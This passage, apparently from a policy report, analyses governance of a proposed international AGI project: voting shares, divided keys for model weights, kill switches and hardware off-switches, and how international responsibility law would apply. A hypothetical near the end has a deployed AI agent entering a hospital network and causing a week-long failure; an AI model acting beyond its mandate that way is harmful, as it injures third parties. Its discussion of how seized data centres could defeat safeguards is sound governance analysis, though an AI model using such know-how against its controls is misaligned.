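| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The result would be different if the treaty required two-thirds of all equity instead of two-thirds of the votes. When companies held 23%, a major decision would need 66.7 of the 77 points that countries could cast. The United States would still need allies, and any group of countries with more than 10.3 points could block the decision. The draft is unclear about which threshold applies, so selling shares to companies could either free the United States from its partners or make it more dependent on them.

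A flat two-thirds requirement protects the smaller members only while the largest one holds less than two-thirds of the vote. Intelsat's interim rule avoided this problem by requiring 12.5 points on top of the largest member's vote, so the United States needed other members' support however large its share became.

### The founders' vote

As another safeguard, Forethought's main text would require at least two-thirds of the founding members to agree to any major decision, with each founder counting equally. With nine founders, the United States would need the agreement of five others. Any four founders could block a decision, so the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which Forethought chose for their importance to the chip industry, could do so together.

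The treaty text in the appendix leaves this safeguard out and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. This may well be an oversight, but it matters a lot because the appendix counts amendments to the treaty as major decisions. Without the founders' rule, a United States with 67.5% of the votes could rewrite the treaty alone, including any rules about keys and switches.

Even with the founders' rule, the allies would have less say over money than they had in Intelsat. Forethought's examples of major decisions include choosing the company that develops the AI, limiting what values the AI may have, deploying a model and releasing its weights. They do not include the budget, which was one of Intelsat's fourteen special matters, or the start of a larger training run. The founders would have some influence over training through a safety policy that needed a two-thirds vote, but the United States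 could probably decide how much the project spent and which research it did first.

Forethought defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join at all. It thinks the likely alternative is American dominance with no formal role for any other country. That is a reasonable argument for an ally to accept 2% of the votes, but the physical safeguards become more important when allies can't rely on winning votes.

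### How a divided key works

Forethought wants the project to encrypt its model weights so that unlocking them requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. In a footnote, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose the secret key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line $f(x) = 7 + 3x$. The three people get the points where $x$ is 1, 2 and 3, so their numbers are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person alone can't find the key, because a line through one point could cross the axis anywhere.

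To require six holders out of nine, the project would use a curve with five random coefficients:

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5.$$

Six points are enough to work out the whole curve, including the secret $s$. Someone with only five points learns nothing about $s$, however much computing power they have, provided that the system's arithmetic leaves every possible secret equally likely.

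Of the 84 possible groups of six among the nine founders, 28 exclude the United States, so six allies could physically unlock the weights against American wishes. The treaty would still forbid them to release the weights, because that would be a major decision and the eight founders other than the United States have only 15% of the equity.

The United States might reject a key that the other members could use without it. Negotiators could instead require the American share plus any five of the other eight. Neither side could then unlock the weights alone, but the United States could lock its allies out by refusing to cooperate. If its government lost interest in the project, the others might never recover the models they had paid for.

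A divided key would be very useful if a host state seized a data centre where the weights were stored but not in use. The American government could take every machine on its soil and still need five more shares of the key. It might get them by pressure or theft, but that would take longer than seizing a building, and the other founders would probably notice.

### Why a running model is harder to protect

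Ordinary chips can't run a model on encrypted weights, so the machines have to decrypt the weights and load them into memory before the model can answer a question. If a government seizes the machines after the founders have used their keys for this, it can keep running the model without the founders' cooperation.

A government that seized the machines while they were running would not need the key, so dividing it among more founders would not help. The founders would have to shut the machines down. Cutting the power would clear the decrypted weights from the chips' working memory and leave only the encrypted copies in storage, as long as nobody had saved an unencrypted copy. Restarting the machines would then require the founders' shares of the key. A shutdown switch and a divided key therefore work much better together than either does alone.

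Frequent restarts would make this arrangement awkward in daily use. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped 466 times from all causes, or nearly nine times a day. Six governments could not meet every time a machine failed. The founders would have to approve a period of use in advance and let trusted equipment hold the unlocked key until that period ended. If they approved a week at a time, a government that seized the site might be able to use the model for up to a week, unless someone shut it down first.

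A long approval would give the host more time to use a model it had seized, while a short one would let a group of founders interrupt the work by delaying renewal. The choice resembles the one between the open-ended Kosovo mandate and the expiring Gaza mandate.

### One government or six

Forethought wants the leaders of every founding member to have access to *kill switches* that shut down the project's data centres. These would protect the other founders if the United States took full control of the machines after creating AGI. The draft does not specify how many founders would have to act together.

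If one founder were enough, the switch would almost certainly be available in an emergency. But each founder could also shut down the project over a trade dispute or by mistake. Suppose that each of the nine has a 1% chance of doing this in any year, independently of the others. Over ten years, the chance of at least one unwanted shutdown is

$$1 - 0.99^{9 \times 10} \approx 60\%.$$

Some founders might use the switch as a threat. New Zealand, with perhaps 1 or 2% of the votes, would have as much power to halt the project as the United States, and would be in a much stronger position than any small member of Intelsat was.

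Requiring six founders to act would make accidental shutdowns extremely unlikely, but the switch might also fail when the founders needed it. In the case that worries Forethought, the United States is the member taking over, so all six would have to come from the other eight founders. If each had a 70% chance of being willing to act, the chance that at least six would be willing is only about 55%, while at least one almost certainly would be.

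These percentages are only illustrations. Allies talk to one another, and a government considering a shutdown would want to know what the others would do. The United States could also pressure them. With eight small partners, it would need to dissuade only three to prevent a group of six.

Negotiators could require different numbers of founders for different actions. One founder might be able to pause the machines for three days, while a longer shutdown would need four founders and permanent destruction would need six. A mistaken pause does little damage, so it is reasonable to make pausing easier. But a founder with a grievance could call one pause after another, so the treaty would have to limit how often each founder could call one.

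Forethought doubts that the United States would accept kill switches. It offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founding state owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own, so no single government could stop the whole project.

How much protection this gives depends on who owns the chips. If the founders owned them in proportion to their equity, the United States would have 52/67 of them, or about 78%, and would still have those if the other eight founders destroyed all of theirs. If each founder owned a ninth, the other eight could destroy almost 90% of the chips. The United States would be more likely to accept proportional ownership, but that would hardly discourage an American takeover.

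### How ready the technology is

Secret sharing already works. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, has divided a backup key among seven people in different countries, any five of whom can recover it. They almost never need to, so their task is much easier than managing a model in constant use. Forethought itself proposes encrypted weights only "if technically feasible".

Equipment that could hold an unlocked key safely is less mature. Nvidia's H100 and later AI chips offer *confidential computing*, which keeps a customer's data encrypted outside the chip and produces evidence of what software is running. An AI project could use that evidence to release a key only to machines running software the founders had approved.

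This protection works fairly well against an outsider or a dishonest administrator, but it wasn't designed to withstand a hostile government that holds the machines. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix reported in *TEE.fail* that they had defeated the protection in current Intel and AMD server processors. They also showed that this undermined the evidence Nvidia's system relies on. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a host state would have if it seized a data centre. Chipmakers generally treat such attacks as outside what these products are meant to prevent.

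In principle, a model could also run while everything stayed encrypted, so that a seized machine would contain nothing readable. Yu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Cachemir* that their system took just under 100 seconds to produce one *token*, a piece of text about as long as a short word, using a model with eight billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 14 hours. Such systems usually hide only the user's text from the machine's owner, and hiding the weights as well would make them even slower.

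Research on shutdown switches so far consists mainly of designs. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each AI chip. Each circuit would independently check the chip's licence, and the chip would work only while the licence was valid. If several governments had to sign each licence, they could stop the chips by declining to renew it, without sending a message to a seized site. Petrie argues that manufacturers could make the circuits from standard components, but chips with such a switch would still have to be designed, tested and produced.

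Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues describe a more flexible system in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A separate processor would monitor how each AI chip was used and enforce rules that the chip's operators had agreed to. An enclosure would protect both the processor and the chip from tampering. The system could enforce a limit on training, for instance, as well as shut a chip down. It would also need much more testing, because a flaw in the shared design could affect every data centre at once.

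In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues studied the related problem of how states could check one another's use of AI chips. They think states could eventually combine security features in the chips with separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers. But they found that many of the necessary technologies did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

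Chipmakers may resist too. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer wrote that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers or hostile governments could use a hidden control to disable important systems. A switch that nine governments had openly agreed on would be easier to justify than a secret one, but anyone who stole enough signing keys could still turn off the whole project.

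Even if manufacturers agreed to add the new circuits, the chips already in data centres would not have them. A project that started soon would have to use ordinary chips for its first few years, with staff from several founders at each site to watch the machines and control access to the power supply.

Governments have shared physical control in this way before. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain's air force operated Thor missiles with American nuclear warheads. A British officer and an American officer each had to turn a key before a launch, which gave both governments a veto, but the missiles and the American key-holders were on British bases. American officials worried more generally about how well a few guards could protect nuclear weapons on allied soil, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe. Those locks had to keep the weapons unusable almost all the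 time, whereas an AI project would need a lock that let its staff work with the model all day but kept a government that had taken over the building from using the model.

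## Who is responsible when operation and final authority are separated

If several governments share control of an AI project and it harms someone, the victim has to work out whom to hold responsible. People harmed by peacekeeping missions have the same problem, because one body often directs the soldiers while another has the final say. The best-known ruling on this is the European Court of Human Rights' *Behrami and Behrami v. France and Saramati v. France, Germany and Norway* (2007).

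### Two complaints from Kosovo

On 11 March 2000, eight boys were playing in the hills near Mitrovica, Kosovo, when they found unexploded cluster bombs that NATO had dropped the year before. One boy threw a bomb into the air. The explosion killed Gadaf Behrami, who was 11 or 12, and blinded his brother.

French troops led the forces in that area as part of KFOR, the NATO-led mission that kept order in Kosovo. According to a police report, a French officer accepted that KFOR had known about the bombs for months but had not made them a high priority. KFOR marked the site the day after the explosion. When the boys' father complained, the French claims office replied that mine clearance had been the UN's job since July 1999. The UN told the Court that its mission was not responsible for the failure to clear these bombs because KFOR had never passed on their location.

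Ruzhdi Saramati complained about his detention by KFOR, which held him for about six months. UN police first arrested him in April 2001 on suspicion of attempted murder, and Kosovo's Supreme Court freed him in June. In July the police asked him to collect his belongings, then arrested him again on the orders of KFOR's Norwegian commander, who considered him a security threat. His lawyers repeatedly asked the trial court to release him, but it answered that KFOR was entirely responsible for his detention.

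The European Court of Human Rights first determined which body was responsible for each task. KFOR's mandate included detaining people for security reasons. UNMIK, the UN's civil administration, had taken over supervising mine clearance by October 1999. Because UNMIK was an organ of the UN, its failures were attributable to the UN.

KFOR's actions were harder to attribute, because its commander reported to NATO. The Court thought the key question was whether the Security Council had "retained ultimate authority and control so that operational command only was delegated". It found that the Council had. The UN Charter allowed the Council to delegate this power, and the Council had done so expressly and in advance, in a resolution that set KFOR's aims and required its leaders to report back. The states that sent troops still disciplined and equipped them, but the Court saw no evidence that any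 of these states had given orders about Saramati's detention.

In principle, then, both acts were attributable to the UN. But the UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the Court could not hear a case against it. The Court also refused to review what states had done under the Council's mandate, because doing so would interfere with the UN's work of keeping the peace. Several governments had warned that states would be less willing to send peacekeepers if they could be held liable. A majority of the judges declared the complaints inadmissible, and no state was held responsible for either act.

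The Court also considered the clause in Resolution 1244 that lets any permanent member veto an end to the mandate. It did not think this alone deprived the Council of ultimate authority. The Council could therefore have "ultimate authority and control" over a force it might never be able to recall. In terms of the three tests, the Court looked at legal control and required very little physical control.

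### What the critics objected to

Milanović and Papić (2009), in *As Bad as It Gets*, argue that the decision entirely contradicts the established rules on responsibility and is doubtful policy. They think the Court wanted to avoid two harder questions: whether the Convention applied to European soldiers in Kosovo, and whether a Security Council resolution could override it. They also trace some of the Court's wording to Sarooshi's work on how the Council delegates its powers.

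Van der Toorn, in *Attribution of conduct by State armed forces participating in UN-authorised operations*, objects that the Court relied on the UN's internal law. That law can show whether the Council was entitled to delegate a power, but not whose act a particular detention was.

The UN did not accept the Court's test either. In June 2008 the Secretary-General reported that the UN was responsible in Kosovo only to the extent of its "effective operational control". This was consistent with the UN's earlier position on a French-led operation in Rwanda, which the Security Council had authorised in 1994. In a letter quoted in the United Nations yearbook on international law, the Secretary-General denied that the UN was responsible for the operation because the force had been under national command.

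These objections are convincing, but a better test would not necessarily have helped Saramati. The Court found that NATO's command of KFOR was effective. If that is right, his detention was probably NATO's act, and NATO is not a party to the Convention either. The Behrami family might have had a stronger case, because the French-led troops knew about the bombs. The family would still have had to show that France, rather than NATO or the UN, had decided to leave the bombs there.

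The decision left people in Kosovo with few other options. Knoll points out that UNMIK was immune in criminal and civil matters unless the head of the mission waived its immunity. Later in 2007 the Strasbourg court applied the same reasoning to Bosnia, where officials had complained about their dismissal by the High Representative. The court attributed his conduct to the UN, although the group of states that oversees him is not a UN body.

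### The International Law Commission's rules

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on the responsibility of international organizations in June 2011. The Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* reproduces the text. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat the Commission's drafts as good evidence of customary law.

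An organisation is responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Under Article 6, the acts of its own organs and agents are attributable to it. Under Article 7, the conduct of people whom a state has placed at the organisation's disposal is attributable to the organisation if it "exercises effective control over that conduct".

The Commission's commentary, which an Italian university hosts as *Progetto di articoli sulla responsabilita internazionale delle organizzazioni internazionali* (2011), explains when Article 7 applies. If a state lends an official to an organisation completely, the official's acts are the organisation's alone. But a government can still discipline and prosecute the soldiers it lends, so attribution of their conduct depends on who controlled the particular act. The Commission thought it would be difficult,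 for example, to attribute to the UN the conduct of the contingents in Somalia that looked to their own governments for orders. A Brussels court reasoned similarly about Rwanda, holding that the commander of the Belgian contingent acted for Belgium when, in April 1994, he abandoned a camp in Kigali where refugees were sheltering.

The Commission's commentary mildly criticises the *Behrami* test, observing that ultimate control "hardly implies a role in the act in question". It also accepts that the same act can sometimes be attributed to both a state and an organisation. An agreement between the two about who pays does not bind the victim. For example, the UN's model agreement with troop-contributing states makes the UN liable to third parties and lets it recover the money from the state in cases such as gross negligence, but it does not remove any claim the victim has against the state.

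States can also be responsible for their own part in an organisation's wrongdoing:

- **Aid, direction and coercion (Articles 58 to 60).** A state is responsible if it knowingly helps the organisation commit a wrongful act, directs and controls the act, or forces the organisation to commit it.
- **Evasion (Article 61).** A state may not get around one of its own obligations by causing an organisation to do what the state itself has promised not to do. If a state had agreed by treaty never to build a certain weapon, it could not arrange for a joint laboratory to build it.
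- **Acceptance (Article 62).** A state is responsible if it has accepted responsibility towards the victim, or led the victim to rely on it. The articles presume that this responsibility is secondary, so the victim would normally go to the organisation first.

A state is not responsible for an international organisation's actions merely because it is a member, or because it voted for a harmful decision in line with the organisation's rules. As Knoll explains, the argument for this is that if members were generally liable for what their organisation did, they would intervene in almost all its decisions, and it would lose its independence. The Institute of International Law, an association of leading international lawyers, took the same position in 1995 after the collapse of the International Tin Council.

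The drawback is that states can set up an organisation with little money and leave its victims with a claim worth almost nothing. Article 40 does little about this, because members must take only the steps that the organisation's rules require to help it pay compensation, and the rules may not require any.

### Al-Jedda

The Strasbourg court moved away from *Behrami* a month after the Commission adopted its articles, in the case of Hilal Al-Jedda (Messineo 2011, *Things Could Only Get Better*). Al-Jedda, a dual Iraqi and British national, was arrested in Baghdad in October 2004, and British forces held him in Basra for more than three years without charge. The British government argued that his detention was the UN's act because the British troops belonged to a multinational force that the Security Council had authorised.

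The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this argument in 2007. Without criticising *Behrami*, the majority found the facts different because nobody could realistically claim that the UN commanded American and British forces in Iraq. One judge dissented on this point. Al-Jedda still lost because the majority held that the Council's resolutions overrode his right to liberty.

Hilal Al-Jedda, whom British troops had detained in Iraq, won his case at the European Court of Human Rights on 7 July 2011. The court held that the UN Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority and control over the troops, so the detention was attributable to Britain. It also held that the Council's resolutions had not displaced his rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, and awarded him €25,000.

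Messineo concludes that *Behrami* should no longer count as good law for operations that the UN authorises but doesn't run. The Court did seem to be heading that way. But the judges applied both tests and found the conduct attributable to Britain under both, so they never had to choose between them. Later courts could still follow *Behrami*.

### Srebrenica in the Dutch courts

The Dutch courts had a more difficult case, because the soldiers were under UN command. In July 1995 a Dutch battalion was guarding Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that the Security Council had declared a safe area. Bosnian Serb forces captured it on 11 July and killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys over the following days. Thousands of people had fled to the battalion's compound.

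Hasan Nuhanović worked there as an interpreter for the UN. The battalion let him stay but made his brother leave, and their father went too. It also sent away Rizo Mustafić, an electrician who worked for the battalion. Bosnian Serb forces killed the brother, the father and Mustafić. Nuhanović sued the Netherlands, as did Mustafić's family.

The trial court attributed the battalion's conduct to the UN, but in 2011 the Court of Appeal in The Hague held the Netherlands responsible for the three deaths. The deaths followed the fall of the town, when the Dutch government was closely involved in evacuating the battalion and the refugees. The Court of Appeal also gave weight to the government's power to prevent the removals. The Commission's commentary describes this as a wide reading of effective control, since it covers what a government had the power to stop as well as what it ordered.

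The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the result in *Nuhanović* in September 2013. It accepted that the same conduct could be attributed to both the UN and the Netherlands, so it did not need to decide whether the UN had also been in control.

The Mothers of Srebrenica, an association representing about 6,000 relatives, brought a much larger claim, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2019. It held the Netherlands responsible for the battalion's part in the evacuation only from 11 pm on 11 July 1995, and it limited liability to about 350 men who had been inside the compound. The battalion should have let these men choose to stay. But the Bosnian Serbs would probably have found them anyway. The Supreme Court put the men's chance of escaping at 10%, so it made the state liable for 10% of the relatives' losses. The Court of Appeal had set the figure at 30%.

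The Security Council's authority over the mission did not change between the morning of 11 July and midnight, but responsibility shifted because the Dutch government had become more involved in what the soldiers did. A court that considered only ultimate authority and control would have missed this shift.

### British courts after Al-Jedda

British judges stayed closer to *Behrami*. In *Kontić* (2016), relatives of Serbs who disappeared in Kosovo in 1999 sued the Ministry of Defence, claiming that British soldiers in KFOR had failed to protect the victims. The High Court gave *Behrami* great weight as a precedent and held that the soldiers' conduct was attributable to the UN.

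British courts did not let the government use an international mandate to avoid responsibility when it had followed its own policy. Serdar Mohammed, an Afghan, sued Britain because its troops had held him for more than three months in 2010. They were part of an international force whose rules limited detention to 96 hours. In 2014 the High Court was willing to attribute the force's acts to the UN, but not a detention that broke the force's rules.

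The families in *Kontić* might have had a better chance of winning in The Hague, where the judges would have looked more closely at who directed the soldiers. A victim's chances can depend a good deal on which country sent the troops.

### The Überlingen collision

Under German domestic law, a state has been held liable for an operator it did not direct. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided above Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Skyguide, a company owned by the Swiss state, was controlling that part of German airspace from Zurich. One controller was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment. He told the airliner's crew to descend just as their automatic warning system issued an instruction to climb.

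The airline sued Germany for the loss of its plane, and in 2006 a court in Konstanz ruled in its favour. Air traffic control is a sovereign task under Germany's constitution, and Germany had let the Swiss company Skyguide do it without a valid treaty transferring the task. The court therefore treated Skyguide's mistakes as Germany's own. Germany appealed but settled with the airline in 2013, so no higher court ruled on the question.

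Under the Commission's test, Germany would probably not have been responsible for the controller's actions, because he didn't take instructions from Germany. The Konstanz court gave more weight to who was supposed to do the job. A proper treaty might have changed the outcome, and the four states that use EUROCONTROL's centre at Maastricht have one.

### Immunity from suit

Identifying the responsible party does little good if no court can hear the claim. The Mothers of Srebrenica sued both the UN and the Netherlands. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the UN was immune, and a year later the European Court of Human Rights agreed, even though the relatives had no other way to bring a claim against the UN.

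The 1946 convention on the UN's immunities also requires the UN to provide some way of settling private claims, but the UN does not always do so. In October 2010 peacekeepers from Nepal brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. That December the Secretary-General apologised and proposed spending $400 million to fight cholera and help the victims, but governments contributed only a small part of it.

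Other organisations may have less protection. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that organisations relying on a general American statute, rather than a treaty of their own, have only the immunity of a foreign government, which doesn't cover commercial activities. Fishermen and farmers had sued the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, over a power plant in India that it had lent money for. They eventually lost because the conduct they complained about had mostly taken place in India. An AI body that sold access to its models could face a similar claim, unless its treaty gave it wider immunity.

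### An AI agent damages a hospital network

No court has yet decided who is responsible for an international body's AI system, but the existing rules can be applied to a hypothetical case. A joint body runs a model from a data centre in state A, using staff on loan from state B. The body's board votes, with state C against, to deploy the model as an agent that finds and repairs security flaws in public networks. The agent enters a hospital network in state D, which is not a member, and changes some software. The network fails for a week, and the hospitals lose €40 million.

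D has to show whose conduct this was. The articles define an organisation's agent as a "person or entity" that it has charged with one of its functions. An AI system could arguably be such an entity, and Article 8 would then make the organisation responsible even if the system exceeded its instructions. A court would more likely treat the system as equipment and examine the conduct of the people who deployed it and failed to stop it.

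Under the *Behrami* test, the body alone is responsible, because its board had the final say over the deployment and had delegated only operational authority to B's engineers. If the Security Council had created the body under Chapter VII and kept overall control, the act might be attributable to the UN.

Under the effective control test, responsibility depends on who controlled the engineers. If state B lent them completely to the body, their acts count as the body's. If B could still discipline them or give them orders, a court would ask who directed this deployment. If the engineers followed the body's director, the body would be responsible. But if an alarm went off on the first day and B's government told them to keep the agent running, B could be responsible, perhaps together with the body.

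B might not owe the full amount. If a court thought that a prompt shutdown would have had a 25% chance of saving the network, the Dutch Supreme Court's method would make B liable for

$$0.25 \times €40 \text{ million} = €10 \text{ million}.$$

D could still claim the rest from the body, though it could not recover more than €40 million in all.

The Hague appeal court looked at who could have prevented the harm, which would matter a lot for kill switches. A government that could shut down the data centre on its own, and knew what the agent was doing, might share responsibility if it did nothing. This would stretch the Dutch ruling, because the soldiers at Srebrenica belonged to the Dutch army, while these engineers might not work for the government with the switch. Even so, governments might hesitate to ask for a switch that exposed them to claims. If six governments had to act together to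 use it, it would be harder to blame any one of them.

State A's responsibility depends on what it knew. Hosting the data centre does not make the body's acts A's own. But in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. A's police could not enter the data centre without permission, but A could cut off its electricity. If A learned of the damage on the first day and left the power on, D would have at least an arguable claim against A.

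C is not responsible, and would not have been even if it had voted in favour, provided the board followed its rules. But if the body's treaty requires members to cover its debts, C will still have to help compensate the hospitals.

| | Whose act under *Behrami*? | Whose act under effective control? | Other grounds for a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint body | The body's | The body's, if it directed the engineers | None needed |
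| State A (host) | Not A's | Not A's | Knowingly letting its territory be used |
| State B (staff) | Not B's | B's, if it directed the engineers | Knowingly aiding or directing the body |
| State C (opposed) | Not C's | Not C's | None, unless it accepted responsibility |

D must also show that the responsible party breached an obligation it owed to D. States have a general duty not to cause serious damage in one another's territory, but governments disagree about how it applies to computer networks. It is even less clear what a joint AI body would owe to a state that has not signed its treaty.

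### Where state D could sue

The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states. D could sue A or B there if they had accepted the court's jurisdiction, but it could not sue the body.

The hospitals could perhaps win a judgment against the body in D's own courts, because an organisation's immunity usually comes from a treaty and D has not signed this one. But if the body's money and machines were all in A, the hospitals would need A's courts to enforce the judgment, and A has promised the body immunity.

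Suing B in D's courts would be harder, because states are generally immune from one another's courts. Many countries make an exception for damage done on their territory, but judges disagree about whether this exception covers damage done by computer from abroad. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a claim that Ethiopia had infected a man's computer in Maryland with spyware, because part of the wrongdoing took place outside the United States. In 2022 an English judge allowed a similar claim against Saudi Arabia to go ahead.

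The hospitals' best option may be to sue B in B's own courts, as the Srebrenica families did in the Netherlands. They would need evidence that B's government had interfered, and the body's secrecy rules might prevent them from getting it. If B were a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, patients could also apply to the European Court of Human Rights, but they would have to show that they were within B's jurisdiction. In 2001 the court rejected a claim by relatives of people killed when NATO bombed a television station in Belgrade because, as Knoll notes, the states involved did not control the area. An AI agent working remotely gives a state even less control over an area than bombing does.

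Negotiators could avoid much of this by writing liability into the treaty, as they have done for space. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. If an international organisation that has accepted the convention is liable, the victim's government must first claim from the organisation. If the organisation hasn't paid the sum due within six months, each member that is a party to the convention is liable for the full amount.

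Under a similar rule for AI, D would not need to prove who had directed the engineers. It could claim the €40 million from the body and, if the body did not pay, from A, B or C. C would be liable for a deployment it had voted against, so states that expected to lose important votes would have good reason to ask for a veto or stay out.
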